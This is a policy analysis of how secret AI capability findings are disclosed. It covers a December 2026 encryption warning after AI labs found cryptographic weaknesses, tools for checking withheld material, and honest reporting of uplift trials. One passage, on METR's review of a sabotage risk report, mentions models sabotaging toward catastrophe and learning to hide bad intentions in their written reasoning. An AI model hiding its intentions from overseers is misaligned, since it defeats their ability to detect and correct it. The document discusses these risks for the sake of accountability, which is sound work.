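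*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects suggestions from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One was to let qualified outside testers examine the models too, since the government may not keep up with the pace of releases. Another was to allow more than 30 days for testing, because outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, welcomed the cut because it meant labs could take part without delaying their models. A secret assessment may therefore be rushed, and readers of a public summary would need to know how long the testers had.

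Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote on June 26 about the reported ban on CAISI's publications to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, one of whom had reportedly helped to impose it. He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which left the administration to decide what was possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports help American researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models. The reports that followed in July served the second purpose well.

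Congress has more leverage over GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House set up under the same order. Companies that share information through it appear to rely on legal protections that expire unless Congress renews them, and a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress could require a regular unclassified report as a condition of renewal, and that report could also cover the NSA's tests.

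## How was the December 2026 encryption warning received?

On December 2, 2026, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption that people use every day, but did not say which encryption. Over the next few days, engineers, investors and reporters tried to work out what the companies had found and how much it mattered.

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that no existing computer can solve in a reasonable time. RSA, which dates from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the discrete logarithm problem, and its most common versions use numbers about 256 bits long. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but NIST has already approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are based on lattices, which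 are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

### Two attacks published in full

In July, Anthropic had published two new attacks on encryption and withheld few details. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the company's model Mythos Preview found them for roughly $100,000 each.

One attack is on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. NIST was considering HAWK as an additional post-quantum standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a better attack. The new attack cut the expected work for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would take away much of its appeal.

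The other attack is on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on 7 rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still infeasible because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing.

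Anthropic released both papers, code that runs the HAWK attack, and the model's reasoning when it found the main idea for the AES attack. The company had told HAWK's designers in June and had consulted academics, US officials and companies. Publication put no users at risk, because HAWK was only a candidate and the full AES cipher was unaffected. It also let outsiders check the work, and checking was hard. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

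Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. It wanted universities, government and industry to help answer.

### Private reports and an early leak

VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research. According to a Reuters report summarized in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had more or less stopped in November.

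Anthropic and OpenAI have declined to publish exactly when they made their discoveries. But in July Anthropic called the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest it had found so far, so it probably found the secret weaknesses between then and October, though it may have had an earlier result whose importance it had not yet recognized.

The secret began to leak on November 30, when The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a passage in which Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The fields he put off limits included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, which underlie RSA, elliptic curves and the main post-quantum standards respectively. Outsiders could therefore tell almost nothing from the list about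 where the trouble was.

On the same day, Anthropic published papers on a new theoretical attack on lattices. It had shown the results in advance to the US government and to a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the panel said the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences for current systems, but wrote that they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the kind that NIST's new standards use. This gave people a reason to question the new standards two days before the government told everyone to adopt them quickly.

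### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

On December 2 the NSA published a notice listing steps for operators of the government's most sensitive networks to take. The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office issued a joint statement for a wider audience. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, then endorsed the government's guidance. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning was "quite rare."

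| Date | Who | How serious it is | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | NSA | A "significant threat", together with quantum computing | Speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately |
| December 2 | NSA and two other US agencies | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Upgrade "expeditiously" |
| December 3 | UK officials | "No immediate threat" | Act urgently |
| December 3 | NIST | No clear assessment of the secret findings | Speed up the move, with critical systems first |
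| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Follow the NSA's steps |

These statements can all be true, because a threat may be serious without being immediate. But the two American statements of December 2 gave very different impressions, so people who had seen only one could reasonably disagree about whether to worry. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) described a "strange tension" in the official information that day. The NSA wanted operators to move at once, yet the first of its six steps was to make an inventory.

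The phrase "immediate and widespread" also makes the agencies' denial weaker than it sounds. The denial would still be accurate if an attack were immediate but not widespread, as it might be if only a rich government could afford it. Anthropic and OpenAI dropped "and widespread", which makes their denial stronger, but they added "to the public", so it does not rule out attacks on a few important targets. The three agencies also introduced their view as "our current assessment", the sort of phrase that was cut from the Iraq white paper, while the companies stated theirs as fact. Neither the agencies nor the companies gave a confidence level.

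NIST sets the civilian encryption standards, so its December 3 statement should have helped most. It said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring older ones. But Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, noticed that the sentence about confidence referred to the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he objects that NIST doesn't seem to have addressed the secret findings at all.

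On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies would not publish their methods.

Nobody involved has officially disclosed:

- which algorithm is weaker than people thought, or at what key size;
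- what type of attack it is, including whether it needs a quantum computer;
- how much time and money an attack would take.

The most important omission for deciding how worried to be is the number of steps the new method takes. The best publicly known attack on a sound 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps every second would need about ten trillion years to finish. If the new method took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the same machine would need about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would call the curve broken because it gives less protection than intended, but bank accounts would not be in danger. If the method took 2⁸⁰ steps, the machine would need two weeks. The government said the discoveries "impact the security" of some encryption, which could describe either the 40,000-year attack or the two-week one.

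### Reading the NSA's list

Operators could not follow the NSA's advice without knowing which encryption to look for, so the notice had to include some specifics. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains the encryption code for the Go programming language, used them to infer what was wrong. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, pointed to several clues:

- The NSA credited AI companies with the discoveries and mentioned no advance in quantum computers, so the attack probably runs on ordinary ones.
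- It told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That includes P-256, a common 256-bit curve.
- It also listed EdDSA, a signature method whose usual version relies on another 256-bit curve, and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about the same size.
- It did not list RSA, and it offered RSA and P-384 as stopgaps.

Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA and P-384 might be good enough for a while. He also noticed that the NSA now allowed a hybrid method, which combines a 256-bit curve with a post-quantum algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, and he took the change as a sign that it was in a hurry.

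The list may not be new, and if the NSA would have published it whatever the companies had found, it is not evidence about the finding. The NSA told operators to look for methods missing from its approved lists, one of which dates from 2015 and already excluded P-256. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so a method's absence does not mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA did not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems.

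One footnote is harder to explain this way. In it, the NSA accepted that some old systems may need RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which is usually estimated to be weaker than P-256 and was not approved by the 2015 list either. Since the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA while telling people to hunt for P-256, it seems to have lost more confidence in P-256 than in RSA. But it may have been thinking only of equipment that supports nothing else, so Valsorda's conclusion is probable rather than established. Even if the conclusion is right, the resources needed for an attack remain unknown.

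The NSA could have revealed less by telling everyone to abandon both RSA and elliptic curves, but operators who cannot yet install post-quantum encryption would then have had no advice on what to use in the meantime. The imaginary safety agency that warned about a faulty lock faced the same trade-off.

### Briefings, sources and the price of bitcoin

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects posts on X by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. Prince confirmed that Cloudflare "were briefed on something", called it "a big deal" and told people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wrote "We're not doomed" and added that there was still time.

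Prince knew more than Valsorda, but that doesn't settle their disagreement about RSA. Prince may have known of a weakness in RSA, or he may have wanted to keep the message simple because a quantum computer would eventually break both methods. A company with RSA certificates could not tell from his posts whether the certificates were a reasonable stopgap or part of the emergency.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, added to a December 3 blog post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. This agrees with Valsorda's reading, but the source is anonymous and may have relied on the same public clues. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumors had gone from vague to specific by December 5. Rumors can become more specific without new information if people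 repeat the most detailed guess they have heard.

Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the government's advisories. He described the move to post-quantum encryption as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Geller (2026) also reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

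Elon Musk wrote on X that "older protocols are no longer secure". Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the price of Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove who owns which coins, fell to a two-year low. In *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal attributed the drop to worries about whether the coins would stay secure. This is plausible, though the price must already have been fairly close to a two-year low. Segal objected that the official warnings did not support Musk's claim, and blamed AI hype and social media for drawing attention away from dull advice about inventories. The officials are also partly to blame, because readers had no details with which to correct Musk.

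Some people suspected that the NSA had already known about the weakness. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 because it had found a weakness, and kept quiet so that it could spy on others. On this theory, the NSA spoke up in 2026 only because AI could now find the weakness too. The theory fits the dates, but it would fit almost any weakness in P-256 that AI found after 2015.

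People also used an August 2015 NSA statement to interpret the December 2026 warning. The earlier statement had urged people to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, and its wording and timing puzzled many readers. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, examined the theories that followed, several of them about what the NSA might know about elliptic curves. The statement's influence more than a decade later shows that an unexplained warning can mislead readers long after the event that prompted it.

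### Buying time

Officials and the AI companies withheld the details mainly to give defenders time. A vendor can often fix a faulty program with one update, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program and device that uses the method, and replacing them all takes years. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. Hospitals and water utilities are less well equipped than these companies and will probably need much longer.

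Giving people time to upgrade their encryption is a strong reason to withhold a working method. The reason is weaker for traffic that spies have already recorded, because upgrading later doesn't protect old messages and secrecy only delays when someone reads them. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can.

Defenders may not get much time, though. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately within a few months of each other, and they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". This suggests that a well-funded foreign lab could make similar discoveries, although it doesn't quite prove that one lab can repeat another's, because the two may have found different weaknesses.

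Soghoian worries more about the harm from silence. Academic cryptographers, who would normally explain such a finding, have mostly said nothing about it. He understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to information if they speak. He fears that panic will lead to an upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning, and that the rush could bring down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government, because many people in the field distrust the NSA.

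His concern about hasty upgrades is reasonable, but publishing the attack would probably make the rush worse, since operators would then be racing against criminals. His concern is a better argument for letting independent experts say publicly how urgent the problem is than for releasing the method.

Officials may also want to restrict the research itself. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relays a December 6 Reuters report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering rules for AI-powered work on cryptography. The rules would require security clearances for people doing sensitive work and give the NSA a "first look" at significant findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that companies would have to limit how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

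Accounts of the existing pause differ. Soghoian says the NSA shut the research down, while VandeHei reports a request to stop and is unsure whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reportedly stopped, but did not mention a pause in their statement. They defended testing in the present tense, writing that they test models' abilities before release because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act".

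The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. She had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts said controls on research would hurt national security. A blunter objection, that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", appears in the headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026).

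Goldwasser's argument against a long ban is persuasive. Systems earn trust by surviving attacks, as HAWK failed to do in July, and it was better for Anthropic to find the flaw before anyone depended on HAWK. But the argument is less persuasive against a short pause while companies secure their results, particularly if spies could steal them. The "first look" is the most troubling proposal, because the NSA would learn of each new weakness before the public did and might want to exploit it before issuing a warning.

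### What outsiders can judge so far

The government's clearest mistake was not saying in its first notice whether it meant the lattice papers or something else, and on December 2 nobody outside could tell. Sabin and other reporters noted that the NSA had not explained this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure "messy and confusing", partly because there were two separate findings. One sentence in the notice could have distinguished them without helping an attacker, since Anthropic had already published the lattice work. Without that sentence, some readers may have thought the government was directing them to the encryption that AI had just weakened.

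The decision to withhold the algorithm's name is harder to assess. If Valsorda is right, experts had a good guess within hours, and a hostile government's cryptographers could have read the same list. The people who still didn't know were then mostly those who run ordinary systems, and they had to choose between his advice and Prince's. If he is wrong, some engineers are now replacing the wrong thing first. That work will be needed eventually, but doing it first may leave a more urgent weakness in place.

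The main reassurance is that the threat is not immediate and widespread. Nobody outside the companies and governments can check this yet, and a few months without a known attack would not confirm it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether withholding the method is giving defenders much time, which depends on how quickly defenders upgrade and how close other laboratories are to finding it themselves.

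NIST's promised timetable may be the next useful clue. If NIST retires 256-bit curves well before RSA, Valsorda's reading will look much stronger. If it gives both the same deadline, readers will learn little, because NIST might choose a common date to avoid revealing the answer.

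## Who can check what was withheld?

Readers of the December encryption warning had to take its reassurances on trust. Governments and companies have several ways to let somebody check a public version while the details stay secret. A trusted person can read the original and report back, or the author can publish something that outsiders can check themselves, now or later.

| Arrangement | Who sees the original | What the public gets |
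|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Members and cleared staff | A report, after officials remove secrets |
| Independent reviewer | A few people the developer admits | The reviewer's opinion, often after the developer checks it for secrets |
| Auditor | A firm the developer hires | A signed verdict, with the developer's redactions |
| Cryptographic commitment | Nobody at first | A short code now and the document later |
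| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Proof of one narrow claim |
| Dated release | Nobody, or a few early readers | The document, on a set date |

### Legislators

The US House and Senate intelligence committees can read secret assessments, question officials in private and write reports. But a member who notices that a public version is misleading usually cannot explain why publicly, because the evidence is secret. When Senator Bob Graham objected to the 2002 white paper on Iraq, he had to press the CIA to declassify more of the secret original. The Senate committee's full comparison of the two versions came out 21 months after the white paper and more than a year after the invasion.

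Party politics makes the committees less reliable. Republicans led both committees after the 2016 election, yet the two disagreed about the most contested judgment on Russian interference. Readers who could not see the evidence had no good way to tell which committee was right, although the Senate committee's bipartisan agreement counted in its favor.

Legislators would find it harder to check AI tests. The executive order that set up the NSA's testing program doesn't require a report to Congress. Developers' unredacted reports belong to private companies, so a committee would have to request or subpoena them.

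### Expert reviewers

Specialists can work faster. In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) about ten weeks after receiving the draft.

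METR read the report with and without its redactions, along with an internal review and other unpublished material. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on how much the company had cut, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether any mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were fairly small and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It agreed that they served their two stated purposes of preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. Readers of most redacted documents never learn whether the missing parts matter, but METR reported that only the redactions about how the newer models differed from older ones affected its assessment. METR asked for a summary of that material, and Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had shared.

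The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that it had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look good. A model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

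METR had more trouble checking whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into its models, and it could not publish the company's answers to the list.

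Anthropic also read the review under a nondisclosure agreement before publication and changed nothing. METR had only an informal understanding that the company was checking solely for leaked secrets.

Reviewers who help improve a report can also hide its original flaws. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9. The difference partly reflects Anthropic's improvements, but readers can't see what the first draft got wrong. METR handled this better the following year, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and directed readers to its review of the original (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without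 a major incident.

The main problem with this arrangement is that METR depends on Anthropic for access. No law required Anthropic to invite a reviewer, and a developer that dislikes one review can refuse the next or look for a more lenient reviewer. Reviewers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if nobody asks them for favors. SecureBio discloses whether a developer paid for its work, refuses payment that depends on the result, and states in its reports if it had too little access. These rules help readers recognize a weak review, but they don't require developers to grant access. The IBBIS scheme for biological data partly solves this by taking the decision about access away from the authors.

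### Auditors

From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not cover a dangerous model that took less computing to train.

The auditor must receive everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes under the act. The developer can restrict auditors' note-taking and make them read the material on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit.

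Auditors have to check compliance with a whole section of the act, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows only necessary redactions. They should therefore compare the public summary with the full results, as the Senate committee did for Iraq. But the act does not explicitly require this, so a timid auditor might check little more than the paperwork. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

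The developer also controls how much of the audit other people can read. It must publish a summary and the auditor's report within 30 days, but it chooses the redactions, under rules much like those in California's SB 53. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy, and the developer may still redact the report when they ask for access to it. Another clause exempts any unredacted audits the state holds from public records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. If officials don't, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows that a redaction was unjustified.

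A company that hid a damning finding would still take a risk, because it has to describe and justify its cuts and the lead auditor has to sign the report. But the fines are small for companies of this size. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. On December 3 they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. They face no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,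 so the companies are due to hire auditors before they have to settle the standards. The audits will help the public only if the auditors, or someone they report to, can publish what they find.

### Fixing the text with a code

With a cryptographic commitment, a developer need not show the document to anyone at first, but it can't secretly change the document later. The method uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code. The author combines the document *m* with a long random number *r* and publishes the code:

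*c* = H(*m*, *r*)

Here H is the hash function. When the author later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can run the function on them and check that the result is *c*.

The random number *r* stops people from working out the document by guessing. Suppose a developer commits to the sentence "The model scored N percent on the virus test", where N is a whole number from 0 to 100. Without *r*, anyone who guessed the wording could hash all 101 possible sentences in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. If *r* is 128 random bits long, they would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ random numbers for each sentence. At a trillion tries per second, that would take about ten billion billion years.

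A matching code proves that the text is the one the author committed to, but not that the text is true. If the CIA had committed to its Iraq estimate in 2002 and revealed it after the war, the code would have matched and the estimate would still have been wrong. A dishonest author can also commit to every possible answer and reveal only the right one, so readers need to know about the commitments the author never opens.

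Anthropic used commitments in April 2026, when it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. More than 99 percent of the flaws it found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published hashes of documents about some of the flaws. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. They acknowledged that the hashes proved nothing about the files' contents, and that the files "could be empty".

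Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November 2. By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers details such as the project's name, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The company doesn't list a random value. It probably doesn't need one, because an attacker would have to guess every word of a long technical description, but a developer that committed to a short test result would need one.

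Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so it cannot commit to many guesses and then delete the wrong ones. But it can mark an entry as withdrawn before revealing it, and readers then see only the hash and a date. Anthropic may have a good reason for withdrawing it, such as a retracted finding, but outsiders can't check that reason. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that a hash existed by the time someone else saved a copy.

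So far the ledger has been most useful for checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that Anthropic had not revealed ten flaws that were past its 90-day deadline. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later reported that Anthropic had gone about three months without updating the ledger. The ledger then showed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. The mismatch may just be poor bookkeeping, but outsiders could notice it only because Anthropic had published individual entries they could count.

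Developers could also use hashes to prove that the visible text of a redacted report is unchanged. They would hash each paragraph with its own random number, then hash the list of results to get one code for the whole report, and publish that code before anyone edited the text. In the public version, they would print the hash of each hidden paragraph in its place and supply the random numbers for the visible ones. Readers could then recompute the code and compare it with the published one to confirm that every visible paragraph matched the original word for word. Deleting "we judge" from a visible paragraph, for example, would cause a mismatch.

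The overall code would also strengthen California's law, which makes developers keep the unredacted version of a report for five years. Today, an investigator who obtained that version might have no way to tell whether someone had rewritten it.

### Proving a claim without showing how

A zero-knowledge proof convinces readers that a claim is true without revealing the secret behind it. Google published one in March 2026 for its research on quantum computers. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated that a future quantum computer could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in a few minutes with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the machine's basic units. Earlier estimates were about 20 times as high. They withheld their circuits, the exact sequences of operations the computer would perform.

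*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes a proof that the answer was 5. Anyone can confirm that the program ran correctly, but they can't tell from the proof whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit. The public program simulated it on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations.

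A circuit that failed on 1 input in 100 would have practically no chance of passing all 9,024 tests. One that failed on 1 input in 10,000 would pass them all about 41 percent of the time, but errors that rare would do little to hinder this kind of attack.

The proof shows only that Google has a circuit of a certain size for one important step, adding two points on the curve. Google's estimate of 500,000 qubits and a few minutes also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which experts have to assess in the usual way.

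Less than three weeks later, a Trail of Bits engineer found bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a better proof, in which a fake circuit appeared to need fewer resources than it did. Google's own checking software accepted the result, although the circuit supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But anyone who relied on the proof had also been relying on the code, and Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published that code.

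The secret itself lasted about two months. A French researcher, André Schrottenloher, worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers and published circuits with similar costs. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, had not expected the secret to survive the year. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, gave three reasons against using such proofs for this purpose again:

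- Announcing a secret solution attracts more people to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.
- The proof identifies people whom criminals or spies could force to reveal it.

Gidney now favors open publication. All three reasons would also apply if a company proved that its AI had found a new way to attack encryption, although a secret with no clues in earlier papers might last longer.

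Google could use a zero-knowledge proof because a computer can check a circuit by running it. A few AI capabilities can be checked this way too. A developer might prove that its model had found an input that crashes a particular program, for example, without revealing the input.

A proof can verify only part of most capability tests. For example, a test of whether a model helps novices make a virus depends on people, laboratories and graders' judgment. A proof could show that the testers added up the scores correctly, but not that the participants were novices or that the task resembled real laboratory work. Even a fully automatic test would take a lot of computation to prove, because the prover has to do extra work for every step and a large model takes an enormous number of steps. Proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability is hardest, because a model that fails with one set of instructions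 may succeed with better ones.

### Setting a date and naming someone

Trail of Bits argues that a zero-knowledge proof cannot replace publishing the details later, because defenders use those details. People who find software flaws commonly set a publication deadline in advance. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the deadline is 90 days for flaws it reports before 2027. For later reports, it will be 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a fix comes out. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

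A deadline means that people who want to keep something secret have to explain why they need longer. Exceptions can weaken this requirement. Anthropic may give a software maker 14 more days if it is making progress on a fix, which is reasonable. But Anthropic also reserves the right to change deadlines in "extenuating circumstances". It promises to explain such a change but does not name a person who must approve it. If it named one, outsiders would know whom to ask when a date slipped, as happened with the ten flaws in June.

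Some people can receive the details before the public does. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a US government office collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. The proposal aimed to give these defenders as much time as possible before publication. Without a deadline, the delay could easily turn into permanent secrecy.

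Automatic release suits software flaws better than methods for making a pathogen, because only the flaws can be patched. When the release date for a pathogen method arrives, someone other than the author should decide again whether to publish it, since the author may have a mistake to hide. If the author also published a hash of the withheld material at the start, anyone who eventually read the material could check that it hadn't changed.

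## What should a public capability report contain?

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It recruits 40 people with almost no laboratory experience and gives them all the same harmless exercise, which requires some of the skills needed to make such a virus. Half, chosen at random, can use the model and the internet, while the other half can use only the internet. Twelve of the 20 people with the model succeed, compared with 9 of the 20 without it.

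### One result, three headlines

The success rates are 60 and 45 percent, a difference of 15 percentage points in the model's favor. With so few people, much of that could be luck. Statisticians estimate how much by calculating the standard error of the difference:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.156

The standard error is about 15.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction from the estimate gives a rough 95 percent confidence interval of −16 to +46 points. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the model's true effect.

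A press officer could turn these numbers into any of three headlines:

- **"A third more successes with the model."** Twelve is a third more than nine.
- **"No significant uplift."** The interval includes zero. If the model made no difference, luck alone would still produce a gap at least this big, in one direction or the other, about half the time.
- **"A large effect cannot be ruled out."** The interval goes up to 46 points.

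All three statements are accurate, but each is misleading on its own. "A third more" omits the possibility that the difference is due to chance. "No significant uplift" sounds like evidence of safety, although a test this small would miss most real effects. The model would have to raise the success rate from 45 percent to roughly 85 percent for the developer to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. To detect a true effect of 15 points as reliably, the developer would need about 170 people in each group. "A large effect cannot be ruled out" is true of almost any tiny test, even if the model is useless.

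A public report might fairly say, "Of 20 novices with the model, 12 completed a harmless laboratory exercise, compared with 9 of 20 who had only the internet. The model may have helped, but the test was too small to rule out either no effect or a very large one (95% interval for the difference: −16 to +46 percentage points)." This is longer than the headlines, but it contains no information that would help someone make a virus.

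*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts rules from medicine, economics and other fields, also favors estimates with intervals over a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". For new claims about cause and effect, it sets a significance level of 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. At that level, the interval for the invented test would be −29 to +59 points. A stricter level reduces false alarms, but it makes it even easier to miss a real effect and report "no significant uplift", which is usually the worse error in a test for danger.

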